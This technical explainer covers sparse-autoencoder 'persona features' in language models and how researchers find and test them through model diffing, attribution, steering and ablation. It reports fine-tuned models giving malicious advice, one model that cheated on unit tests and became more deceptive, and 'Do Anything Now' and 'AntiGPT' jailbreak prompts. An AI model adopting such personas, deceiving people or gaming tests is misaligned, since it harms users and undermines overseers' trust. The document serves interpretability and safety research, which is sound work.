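# Sparse-autoencoder persona features and how they behave during a single response

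## What a persona feature is and what counts as persona takeover

A persona feature is a component of a language model's internal activity that responds to a kind of character, such as a villain, a sarcastic critic or a helpful assistant. When researchers amplify or suppress it, the character in the model's output changes. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that splits the model's activity into many small components. In the best-known example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) linked a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o to harmful behaviour that appeared after training on bad advice.

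A chatbot usually speaks as one character, the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. Occasionally the text slips into another voice that nobody asked for. A persona feature has a value at every step of the text, so in principle it could show the slip as it happens.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then draws one token and adds it to the text the model processes at the next step.

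*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, processes text. Each token has its own vector, called the residual stream, which the network's layers update one after another. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final version of that vector. Attention moves information between tokens. At every layer, each attention head computes and stores a key and a value for the current token. The key indicates what kind of information is there, and the value carries that information. For a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and adds the values from the best-matching positions to that token's residual stream. In Llama 3 70B, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 such links into the 101st token (8 heads, 80 layers, 100 earlier positions).

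A character can persist through a response because the keys and values of earlier tokens remain available at every later step. If a response opens in a pirate's voice, it will most probably continue in one. The character can also change this way, because sampling sometimes draws an unlikely token, such as a sneer in an otherwise polite answer, and every later token can then attend to it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) along these lines. The attacker's text makes the response open with agreement, which makes compliance the likely continuation. Marks and colleagues infer this from the mechanism and did not measure any feature token by token to confirm it.

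The stored keys and values depend only on the text so far and the model's fixed weights. A researcher can therefore run a finished response through the same model again, get the same residual-stream vectors, up to rounding, and look for the moment of change.

### The sparse autoencoder

A residual-stream vector has thousands of entries. Interpretability researchers suppose that much of its meaning lies in directions, that is, in fixed patterns across all the entries, and that a model uses many more directions than the vector has entries but only a few of them at any one token. An SAE is an attempt to learn that dictionary of directions. It has two halves:

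$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector at one token and one layer, with $n$ entries, and $m$ is the number of features in the dictionary, usually much larger than $n$. The first line is the encoder. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $m$ rows, one per feature, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a vector of $m$ constants. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero, either by keeping only the $k$ largest (a TopK SAE) or by dropping everything under a learned threshold (a JumpReLU SAE). The result is the sparse activation vector $z$, whose entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The second line is the decoder. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$, the vector that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it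 is active. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ holds $n$ constants. Training adjusts both matrices and both constant vectors to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small over many tokens.

A toy case shows the steps. Let the residual stream have three entries and the dictionary four features:

- feature 1, car repair, with direction (1, 0, 0)
- feature 2, French text, with direction (0, 1, 0)
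- feature 3, a villain's speech, with direction (0, 0, 1)
- feature 4, polite apology, with direction (0.6, −0.8, 0)

Suppose the encoder's rows equal these directions, all constants are zero, and $\sigma$ keeps only the two largest results. For a token with $x = (2,\ 0.1,\ 3)$, multiplying by the encoder gives 2, 0.1, 3 and 1.12. The 1.12 arises mostly because the direction for apology overlaps with the one for car repair, and $\sigma$ sets both it and the 0.1 to zero. So $z = (2, 0, 3, 0)$, which means the car repair and villain features are active and the other two are off. The decoder returns $2d_1 + 3d_3 = (2, 0, 3)$, which misses the original by 0.1 in the second entry. Real SAEs also leave an error, and anyone who looks only at features will miss whatever the error contains.

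Real dictionaries are much larger. Wang and colleagues trained one with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, with 64 features active at each token. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used ready-made SAEs with about 65,000 features per layer for Gemma-3-4B, Google's small open model.

An SAE's training objective contains nothing about characters. People label features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them most and by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's decoder direction while the model runs. Wang and colleagues use "persona feature" only for a feature that represents a simulated character with consistent traits, as opposed to a single trait. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Danilov and colleagues gave Gemma four roles to play, among them an English teacher and a dog named Poppy, and found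 each role spread over many features. Some set a tone, such as "childlike", and others brought in a field of ideas, such as "dog". An SAE may also split one underlying feature into two or three. It is therefore better to treat a persona feature as a partial sign of a character than as the one place where the network represents that character.

### Emergent misalignment and the persona-selection hypothesis

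Much of the work on persona features began with emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten ways to get money quickly. The original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables, while the fine-tuned model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

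The effect appears in many models, though its size varies. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and between 17% and 35% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After fine-tuning on good advice from the same fields, almost none were. The rate also depends a good deal on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that Betley and colleagues measured 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The apparent intent behind the data matters too. When Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

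Marks and colleagues propose *the persona selection model*, a hypothesis that could explain why training a model on one topic, such as cars, changes its answers on another, such as money. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and predicting a speech or a novel well requires predicting the people in it. Under this hypothesis, the model learns a probability distribution over personas, and later training acts as evidence that updates it. Each training example raises the weight of the assistants who would have answered that way and lowers the weight of the rest. For example, someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than most to be malicious or sarcastic, so training on such code raises the weight of malicious and sarcastic assistants, which affects answers on every topic. The conversation then conditions the distribution further. Marks and colleagues do not claim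 that the assistant is one consistent persona, or that a model always stays in character.

Nadaf provides some of the most direct evidence that the structure exists before training on harmful data. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had seen none of that data, process identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and extracted the few directions in which the residual streams differed. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers at rates up to 45.4%. The result comes from one model that was already instruction-tuned, so it doesn't show that the structure originated in pretraining. Removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the data taught,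 as well as the broader misalignment.

According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues offer a rival account, in which a model learns the broad solution because it is easier for the optimiser than the narrow one. Both accounts can be true, since an existing villain persona may be what makes the broad solution easy. A finding by Vetter and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the persona account. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activate the features behind misalignment and found tales of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same content did. Defenders of persona selection can reply that a villainous answer in the assistant's place is much stronger evidence about the assistant than a story about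 a villain. That seems a fair reply, but Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or the model-written phrasing made the difference.

### Persona takeover

A persona takeover occurs when a model writes a response, or the rest of one, as a character other than the assistant and nobody asked for that character. Identifying a takeover requires knowing what was requested, because the response's text shows only whether another character is speaking.

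"Persona takeover" is not an established term. The closest published notion is Danilov and colleagues' Immersive Simulation Mode (ISM), in which a model speaks as a character rather than as an assistant portraying one. They collected 7,500 user messages that asked for neither role-play nor a story, each with a 50-token reply from Gemma. One of the two features they tie to ISM fired at least once in 4.3% of these samples, and in 23% of those in which the user expressed stress. In the samples they read where it fired, the assistant sometimes adopted a theatrical tone and wrote stage directions for itself. Such replies count as persona takeovers, though most are harmless.

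Requested role-play meets only the condition about the speaker. If the system prompt tells Gemma that it is a dog named Poppy and Gemma replies as Poppy, it has followed an instruction. The same ISM feature fired in every Poppy sample, so distinguishing a takeover from requested role-play also requires checking the prompt. Persona jailbreaks are requested role-play too, however harmful the reply. A user who tells the model to become "Do Anything Now", a character without rules, has asked for that character. These jailbreaks still matter for detection because OpenAI found that the toxic persona feature in the chat version of GPT-4o is most active on prompts of this type.

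A harmful answer in the assistant's own voice fails the other condition. For example, the list that begins with robbing a bank has the format of any helpful list and shows no new speaker. Emergent misalignment may well involve a persona inside the network, but a takeover has to be visible in the response, through a name, a self-description or a sustained manner. In a borderline case, Vetter and colleagues amplified a jailbreak-related feature in Gemma 3 27B, and the model spoke as a self-proclaimed "harmful assistant" with cruel plans, sometimes adding that the plans were hypothetical. It still called itself an assistant, but it counts as a different character because a persona is defined by its traits. A rater who went by names would decide otherwise, so researchers need to settle the rule before anyone labels responses.

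Drift over many turns is another distinct process because it unfolds between responses. Danilov and colleagues had another model play an emotional user for ten turns. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ISM feature started at zero and reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn, while in Gemma the corresponding feature was high from the first turn. They took one value per turn, so their measurements don't show how the feature changed within a reply. Drift also doesn't always end in a takeover. On three of the twelve emotional prompts, Llama kept repeating safety refusals. Lu and colleagues measure a related drift with their Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how far a model is in its default assistant character.

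Three questions remain about monitoring a response as the model writes it. Do persona features strengthen as the response proceeds? How do they relate to assistant features, which are tied to the default assistant's identity or habits, and does one group weaken when the other strengthens? How reliably does high persona-feature activation indicate a takeover, given that role-play on request can activate the same features?

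We cannot answer the first of these from most published numbers, because researchers usually pool a feature's activations, reducing the values over many tokens to a single number. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues both averaged over tokens when they compared models before and after fine-tuning, or after good and bad fine-tuning. Suppose three features have activations of 0, 0, 4, 4; 4, 4, 0, 0; and 2, 2, 2, 2 over four tokens. The first switches on, the second switches off and the third stays level, but all three have a mean of 2. To tell them apart, we need the trajectory, which is the sequence of a feature's activations over the tokens of one response.

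## How to find candidate persona features

Most features in an SAE's dictionary have nothing to do with characters. Steering with every feature and grading the results would be impractical, so researchers first need a quicker way to shortlist features. Some compare a model before and after harmful fine-tuning. Others compare good and bad responses from a single model, or compare the model's activity as the assistant with its activity in a role. The shortlisted features still have to pass a steering test.

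### Model diffing in GPT-4o

Model diffing means comparing a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used it to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. They trained their SAE on GPT-4o's base model, which has had no chat training, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They chose the base model because they suspected that the representations behind broad generalisation form during pretraining. They then applied the same SAE to the chat model and its fine-tuned copies. Because the SAE stays fixed, each feature has the same decoder direction in every model, and researchers can compare its activations directly.

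The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature, average the activation over all tokens outside the system message, then subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Rank the 2.1 million features by this increase and keep the top 1,000.
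3. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000 at one fixed strength and keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment. For each of these, try fifteen strengths and take the highest one that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten features with the largest effect.
4. Interpret the ten by reading the texts that activate them most and by listing the vocabulary tokens that their decoder directions favour most.

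A feature's number is its rank in step 2, averaged over nine misaligned models. Eight of these had learned from obviously wrong advice in different fields and one from insecure code. Here are the ten features, with the rank each one gets in a variant of the method that uses only the fine-tuning data:

| Feature | Label | Rank using only fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | toxic persona | 58 |
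| #89 | sarcastic advice | 73 |
| #31 | sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| #55 | sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| #340 | "what not to do" | 795 |
| #274 | conflict in fiction | below 1,000 |
| #401 | miscellaneous fiction and narration | 573 |
| #249 | understatement | 322 |
| #269 | scathing review | 316 |
| #573 | first-person narrative | below 1,000 |

The toxic persona feature, #10 by increase in activation, has the strongest control over misalignment. None of the nine features ranked above it made the list of ten, and only four on that list rank in the first 100. The increase in activation is therefore a coarse filter, and much of the selection came from the steering in step 3.

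In pretraining text, feature #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. One of its top examples is a conversation in which two captured airmen joke about the mansions they fired at. The tokens closest to its decoder direction include "killing", "attackers" and "executions". Feature #89 is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, such as instructions for an executive who wants a hostile workplace. Feature #31 responds to reports of someone else's sarcasm, and #55 to sarcastic remarks by characters in fiction. In chat data, #89, #31 and #55 are all most active when a user tells the assistant to be sarcastic, which is why Wang and colleagues call them "sarcastic persona" features. Their decoder directions are more similar to one another than random pairs are, but they are not duplicates.

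Some of the other labels, such as "understatement" and "first-person narrative", describe a style or genre more than a character, so a feature can evidently push a model towards misalignment without representing any particular speaker. Training on obviously wrong advice tends to raise features #31 and #55, while training on subtly wrong advice tends to raise #249.

Many of the ten stay active over long stretches of a document, and their highest activations often fall on tokens that look unremarkable. In a plot of such a feature through a response, a peak on a comma or a plain noun does not mean the label is wrong.

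### Diffing without a test for the behaviour

An auditor may not have prompts like these 44, which Betley and colleagues wrote to expose misbehaviour they had already found. To test how much the ranking depends on them, Wang and colleagues repeated it with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. As the table shows, the toxic persona and the three sarcastic persona features stayed in the top 100, and eight of the ten stayed in the top 1,000.

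The variant ranks features without an evaluation, but step 3 still requires someone to grade steered answers for a particular fault. An auditor with no such test could notice from the labels of the top features that several concern toxic or sarcastic speakers. Wang and colleagues do not know how well anyone could then establish which features matter.

The candidate features found depend on the behaviour the researcher chooses to measure. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that cheat on unit tests, the model scored zero on the usual misalignment questions but became more deceptive. They then diffed on prompts that test for deception and sabotage of oversight, and found a feature for one character lying to another and a feature for descriptions of crimes.

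All these fine-tuning runs were short and narrow. A long and varied run might change the model's representations so much that the old dictionary fits them badly. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers might then need a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary from the activations of several models.

### The replication in Llama and Qwen

In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice, then looked for similar features in both. They recorded the residual stream only at the last token of the prompt template, just before the response begins. Their prompts were medical questions from the fine-tuning data, so their ranking did not depend on a misalignment test either.

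Let $\bar{x}$ be the original model's average vector at that position and $\bar{x}'$ the fine-tuned model's. Arditi and Chen took the difference and compared its direction with each feature's decoder direction:

$$\delta = \bar{x}' - \bar{x}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\delta \cdot d_i}{\lVert \delta \rVert\, \lVert d_i \rVert}$$

The score $s_i$ is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers kept the 200 highest-scoring features out of 131,072. To choose among these, they used labels written by Claude and a quick steering test on 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet, then picked ten features per model by hand.

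Several of these resemble the GPT-4o features. One Llama feature is most active on "Do Anything Now" prompts that ask for an evil character, and another on "AntiGPT" prompts that ask the model to do the opposite of what it normally would. The Qwen features include one for fictional villains and two for sarcasm. The highest score in Llama was a cosine of 0.134. This is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016. But it covers less than 2% of the squared length of $\delta$, so no single feature comes close to describing what fine-tuning changed.

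The shortlist was fairly stable. Across three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, 145 of Llama's top 200 features appeared every time, including all ten chosen ones. For Qwen, 158 appeared every time, but they included only five of the ten chosen ones.

The features a researcher finds also depend on where they read the activations. One of Llama's ten features is active just before discriminatory speech, for example on an opening quotation mark. Arditi and Chen think they found it because they read the position just before the reply, where information about upcoming text is probably most prominent. Averaging over a whole prompt, as Wang and colleagues did, would dilute a feature that is active at one token.

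### The SAE's training data

Arditi and Chen trained their SAEs on the chat models themselves. About 70% of the tokens came from pretraining text, 30% from chats and 0.5% from data that causes emergent misalignment. To see which data mattered, they trained three more SAEs on layer 11 of Llama, one without the misalignment data, one on chats alone and one on pretraining text alone. The SAE trained only on pretraining text yielded substantially fewer features relevant to misalignment. Chat data worked well even without the misaligned examples.

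They call this result preliminary, and it seems at odds with the GPT-4o work, in which an SAE trained only on pretraining text did contain the toxic persona feature. That SAE had 16 times as many features and over 200 times as much training data. Perhaps a large enough SAE learns features for rare personas whatever text it is trained on, but nobody has tested this by varying size and data separately. Including chat data looks like the safer choice for a small SAE.

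### The need for a control fine-tune

Arditi and Chen also fine-tuned the models on good medical advice, and the "bad" features rose there too. The increase was smaller than after bad advice, but still large enough to surprise Arditi and Chen. They guess, with very little confidence, that chat training strongly suppresses these features and that any further fine-tuning slightly weakens the suppression.

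Subtracting the original model's activations therefore mixes the effect of the bad advice with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Suppose one feature has an average activation of 1 in the original model, 3 after fine-tuning on bad advice and 2.5 after fine-tuning on good advice. A second feature averages 1, 2 and 1 in the same three models. Compared with the original model, the first feature rises by 2 after bad advice and the second by 1, so the first ranks higher. Compared with the good-advice model, the first is higher by only 0.5 and the second by 1, so the second ranks higher. Most of the first feature's rise came from fine-tuning in general, since it also rose by 1.5 after good advice.

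Vetter and colleagues built this control into their method. They ranked features by the difference between a model fine-tuned on bad advice and its counterpart fine-tuned on good advice from the same field (medicine, law or security):

$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{mis}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{align}}$$

Here $\bar{z}_i$ is the feature's activation averaged over tokens and the same 44 prompts. They took the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each field, since features that bad advice weakens can matter too, as in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*.

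Even with the control, most of the top 200 features had no evident link to misalignment. Many detected particular tokens or the structure of a prompt. But in all four models, the list included features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, most clearly in the middle layers. Vetter and colleagues read the labels and chose 25 to 39 features per model for steering. Steering with about a fifth of these produced misaligned answers, while steering with features picked at random from the same 200 almost never did. A feature's rank did not predict its effect.

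This is a good reason to read the labels before spending money on steering, but it means that a causal feature with a dull or mistaken label never gets tested. Three of the four effective Llama features had also appeared in Arditi and Chen's work. Vetter and colleagues used the same SAEs, so both teams chose from the same features, but they ranked them differently.

### The documents behind a feature

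A feature's label depends on the texts used to choose it, and the usual practice of reading twenty or so top examples can mislead. Vetter and colleagues went further for 23 features that produced misalignment. They took a million web pages from an open pretraining corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by each feature's mean activation over the whole page. They used the mean rather than the maximum because one strongly activating token can put an otherwise irrelevant page at the top.

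For some features, the top 1,000 pages concentrate on a few topics. The jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B has the clearest villain profile. Other features respond to text about coercion and control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who present harm as self-defence. Pages for the sarcasm features share a mocking tone but vary much more in subject and genre, and for some features no topic accounts for more than a tenth of the pages. Many of the top pages are opinion posts on politics or morality, or fan-site descriptions of characters.

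These profiles can help distinguish a feature for a kind of character from one for a tone of voice. They also give a reason not to treat every activation as a sign of danger, since an abuse survivor's account can activate the same feature as a villain's speech.

As a check, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a feature's top 1,000 pages. The feature's average activation rose in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight it rose enough to enter the top 200. This suggests that the pages contain something that activates the feature, but it doesn't show that the model originally learned the feature from them. The four models' real pretraining data is secret, and testing the causal claim would require adding or removing such pages during pretraining.

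### Attribution within one model

Model diffing requires two closely related models, and it selects features that changed between them, whether or not those features caused the behavior being studied. Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid both problems by looking for features that made a particular response more likely.

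The search starts with a response $C$ and its loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to $C$. A feature contributed to the response if removing it would raise the loss. Let $x_t$ be the residual-stream vector at token $t$ and $\bar{x}$ the average vector over a large set of prompts. The component of $x_t$ along feature $i$'s direction $d_i$ is $x_t \cdot d_i$. Replacing this component with its average, $\bar{x} \cdot d_i$, and rerunning the model would give the exact change in loss, but doing this for two million features would take two million runs.

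The gradient $g_t = \nabla_{x_t} L$ provides a shortcut. It gives the slope of the loss in every direction at once, and the slope along feature $i$ is $g_t \cdot d_i$. Multiplying this slope by the size of the replacement gives a first-order estimate of the change in loss:

$$\delta_{i,t} = (g_t \cdot d_i)\,(\bar{x}\cdot d_i - x_t \cdot d_i) = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x})\cdot d_i\big)$$

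The score is large and positive when two conditions hold together: more of the feature would make the response likelier (a negative slope), and the feature's direction is already unusually strong. Take three features:

- A villain feature has slope −0.5 and lies 2 above its average. Its score is 1.
- A feature for numbered lists lies 5 above its average, but its slope is 0. Its score is 0.
- A third feature has slope −2 but lies exactly at its average. Its score is also 0.

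Ranking by activation would put the numbered-list feature first. Ranking by slope alone would put the third feature first, because steering with it would have a strong effect, even though it played no part in this response. Ranking by attribution would put the villain feature first.

Dupré la Tour and Mossing applied this to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They chose prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and sampled 35 pairs of responses, each with one aligned and one misaligned response to the same prompt. For each feature, they averaged the score over the tokens of each response, subtracted the aligned response's average from the misaligned one's, and averaged the differences over all pairs. The subtraction cancels much of what the two responses share, such as their topic.

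They then steered with the top 100 features from this ranking and the top 100 by activation difference between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the attribution features could move a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. This is expected because attribution estimates a feature's effect on the misaligned response, while its activation can rise for unrelated reasons. Dupré la Tour and Mossing expect the gap to widen after broader fine-tuning, which would change many more unrelated features. The cutoff of 100 does favour attribution, since six of the ten GPT-4o features in the earlier study ranked below it. The comparison shows that attribution works better when only a few features can be tested by steering, but a longer list ranked by activation might do as well.

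The top attribution feature was the same in this experiment and in a second one, which used 148 pairs to study responses that wrongly validate a user's beliefs. The feature, labeled "provocative", is most active on heated political argument, and its nearest tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". It had the strongest steering effect in both experiments, but it seems closer to a manner of speaking than to a character. Attribution looks for features that cause a behavior, so someone who wants persona features still has to sort the results.

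The estimate fails when the slope changes a lot between the feature's actual value and its average. Integrated gradients, which combine slopes from several points between those values, can reduce this error. The estimate also uses the raw projection onto the decoder direction instead of the SAE encoder's output, so a feature can get a nonzero score at a token where its SAE activation is zero.

The score is also of limited use for studying trajectories, because Dupré la Tour and Mossing take the average over the tokens of the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share those tokens and hence their residual-stream vectors, so only the gradients differ. The score therefore identifies features that were active before the response began and favoured the bad version, but it cannot show when a feature becomes active within the response.

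### Contrast between the assistant, roles and stories

Danilov and colleagues used an ordinary Gemma-3-4B model, which replied as the assistant, played one of four roles, or wrote a story with characters. They then looked for features that distinguished these settings, so they didn't need a misaligned model or a bad response. The dataset had 7,500 assistant replies, 30,000 role-play samples and 5,000 stories. Most of the messages expressed an emotion, because Danilov and colleagues expected emotional exchanges to make differences between speakers more pronounced.

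Features were recorded at two groups of positions in layers 9, 17 and 22. The first group is the five formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, and the second is the word "you" in the message and the word "I" in the reply. Three filters then narrowed the list of features.

The first filter removes sporadic features. A feature must be active at a formatting token in at least 40% of samples. The threshold is this low because each part of a split feature may be active in only some samples. The threshold for pronouns is 60% because a sample often contains several, which gives the feature more than one chance to be active.

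The second removes features that are active about equally often everywhere. Let $p_c$ be category $c$'s share of a feature's activation frequency, where the six categories are the assistant, the four roles and stories. The filter uses the normalised entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_{c=1}^{6} p_c \log p_c$$

and drops any feature with $H$ above 0.95. A feature that is equally frequent in all six has $H = 1$ and goes. One that is equally frequent in five and absent from stories has $H \approx 0.90$ and stays. But a feature that is always active in five categories and active half the time in the sixth has $H \approx 0.99$, so the filter discards some real differences. It also ignores strength. A feature that is active in every sample, but ten times as strongly for one role, would not survive.

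The third filter removes features that depend on the wording of the prompt. Danilov and colleagues changed "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as", and rephrased the request for a story. A feature had to stay active in at least 40% of samples under each rewording. As a harder test, they gave the model the opening of a story to continue, with no request. They put features that failed only this test in a separate "onset-only" group, since these relate to starting a story more than to telling one. They did not apply this filter to the pronouns.

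After these filters and a final check that steering had a consistent effect, fewer than 1% of the features remained:

| Layer | Features active at the chosen positions | Features kept |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11,755 | 108 |
| 17 | 31,357 | 225 |
| 22 | 26,364 | 196 |

The exact counts depend on the thresholds, which Danilov and colleagues describe as heuristic. With the same thresholds and a different family of SAEs, they kept 274, 314 and 417 features at comparable depths in Llama-3.1-8B. The main divisions between assistant, roles and stories appeared there too.

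The remaining features belong to the characters in the experiment, which are a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog. None of them is a villain, so a villain feature would probably fail the first filter. Someone who wants to monitor for hostile characters would need to add some to the role-play prompts.

### Choosing a route

The choice of method depends mostly on which models and responses are available. Diffing suits a model that went wrong after a known round of fine-tuning. For an ordinary chatbot that occasionally slips into another voice, there are no before and after versions to compare, which leaves attribution or a contrast of settings. Attribution seems to fit persona takeover better, because a researcher could pair a response in which another character took over with one in which the assistant kept speaking. However, Dupré la Tour and Mossing used pairs that differed in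 misalignment or undue validation, so attribution's usefulness for takeovers is still a guess.

| Route | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Diffing against the original model (Wang and colleagues; Arditi and Chen) | The model before and after harmful fine-tuning, with test prompts or the fine-tuning data | Causal features whose average activation barely rises; it also admits features that any fine-tuning would raise |
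| Diffing against a good-advice control (Vetter and colleagues) | Two fine-tuned models from the same field, one trained on good answers and one on bad | Features that both kinds of fine-tuning raise equally, even if they contribute to harm |
| Attribution (Dupré la Tour and Mossing) | One model, access to its gradients, and good and bad responses to the same prompts | Behaviour too rare to sample, and features whose effect the first-order estimate gets wrong |
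| Contrast of settings (Danilov and colleagues) | One ordinary model and prompts for each kind of speaker | Characters absent from the prompts, and features that differ between speakers only in strength |

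## How to test whether a feature drives a persona

A shortlisted feature may be active whenever a villain speaks yet have no influence on what the model writes, or it may change the output a great deal yet be unrelated to any character. Researchers therefore first examine the texts that activate the feature and the vocabulary it promotes, and then intervene on it by steering and ablation.

### Top-activating texts and promoted vocabulary

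The texts that activate a feature most strongly show what it responds to, but this evidence is only correlational. It helps to look at both general text and conversations, because a feature learned from novels and web pages may respond to something else in a conversation. Wang and colleagues used web text and a public set of a million chatbot conversations.

A second reading, called the logit lens, compares feature $i$'s decoder direction $d_i$ with the model's output vectors. A transformer has one output vector $u_v$ for each vocabulary token $v$, and the dot product of $u_v$ with the final residual-stream vector sets that token's score as the next token. The tokens whose $u_v$ is closest in direction to $d_i$ are therefore the ones feature $i$ would promote if $d_i$ reached the last layer unchanged.

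A word list is only a rough guide to a middle-layer feature, because half the network's layers come after it. The list for #10, the toxic persona feature, mixes words for killing with "/car" and "allot". The list for #89, the sarcastic advice feature, includes "align", "preferably" and "mission", which don't suggest sarcasm. Yet #89 was among the final ten features, so an uninformative list is a poor reason to discard a feature.

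### Steering up and down

Steering adds the decoder direction to the residual stream at one layer, for every token of the prompt and the response:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \alpha\, s\, \hat{d}_i \quad \text{for every token } t$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, $s$ is the typical length of a residual-stream vector at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports a median length of 14.9 at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, so a strength of 0.4 adds a vector of length about 6 to each token. Adding the vector to a normal model (positive $\alpha$) tests whether the feature can produce the behaviour, and subtracting it from a misaligned model (negative $\alpha$) tests whether that removes the behaviour. Both tests apply the same vector at every token, so they can't show when during a response the feature matters.

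Researchers need a rule for choosing the strength, because a weak push does nothing, a very strong one turns the output to gibberish, and the strength at which this happens varies by feature. Wang and colleagues test fifteen strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and use the greatest that keeps incoherence at or below 10%. For example, if a feature makes 4% of answers incoherent at 0.30, 9% at 0.35 and 14% at 0.40, they report the misalignment at 0.35. They apply the same rule to negative strengths, where it matters even more, since a model that writes gibberish would otherwise seem less misaligned. Vetter and colleagues keep the 10% limit but use whichever strength within it produces the most misaligned answers.

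The limit also depends on what counts as incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu count off-topic and absurd answers, while Vetter and colleagues count only answers that a grader scores below 50 out of 100 for coherence. A sarcasm feature that makes answers absurd would probably reach the limit sooner under the first definition. This is one reason not to compare misalignment percentages across papers.

A single feature can be enough to make a normal model misaligned. When Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B with its jailbreak feature, 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 35% after their most damaging fine-tuning run. They also steered each of three other models with 50 features drawn at random from the 200 that bad advice had raised most. The best misalignment rate within the limit averaged 0.06% for random features in Llama and Gemma 2, and 0.20% in Qwen. For features selected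 by label, it averaged 2.2% in Llama, 4.6% in Gemma 2 and 3.3% in Qwen, even though most of those features did little or nothing.

Steering down also works, but less predictably. Subtracting a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniac declarations brought misalignment close to 1%, whether the model had been fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice. But subtracting the features that produced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the feature matches the mechanism that made that particular model misaligned. Evidently, a feature can make a model misaligned even if fine-tuning did so through a different mechanism.

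### Ablation

Ablation removes only what the feature contributes at each token:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t - z_{t,i}\, d_i$$

In the earlier toy vector $x = (2,\ 0.1,\ 3)$, the villain feature has direction (0, 0, 1) and activation 3. Ablating it gives (2, 0.1, 0), while steering down by 4 gives (2, 0.1, −1), which overshoots zero. At a token where the villain feature is off, ablation changes nothing, but steering still lowers the third entry by 4. Negative steering can therefore suppress a behaviour that the feature was not causing. Mean ablation replaces the feature's contribution with its average over many prompts, because zero may itself be an unusual value.

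### Five kinds of evidence for the toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues rest their interpretation of feature #10 on five observations:

1. In the base model, the web texts that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters.
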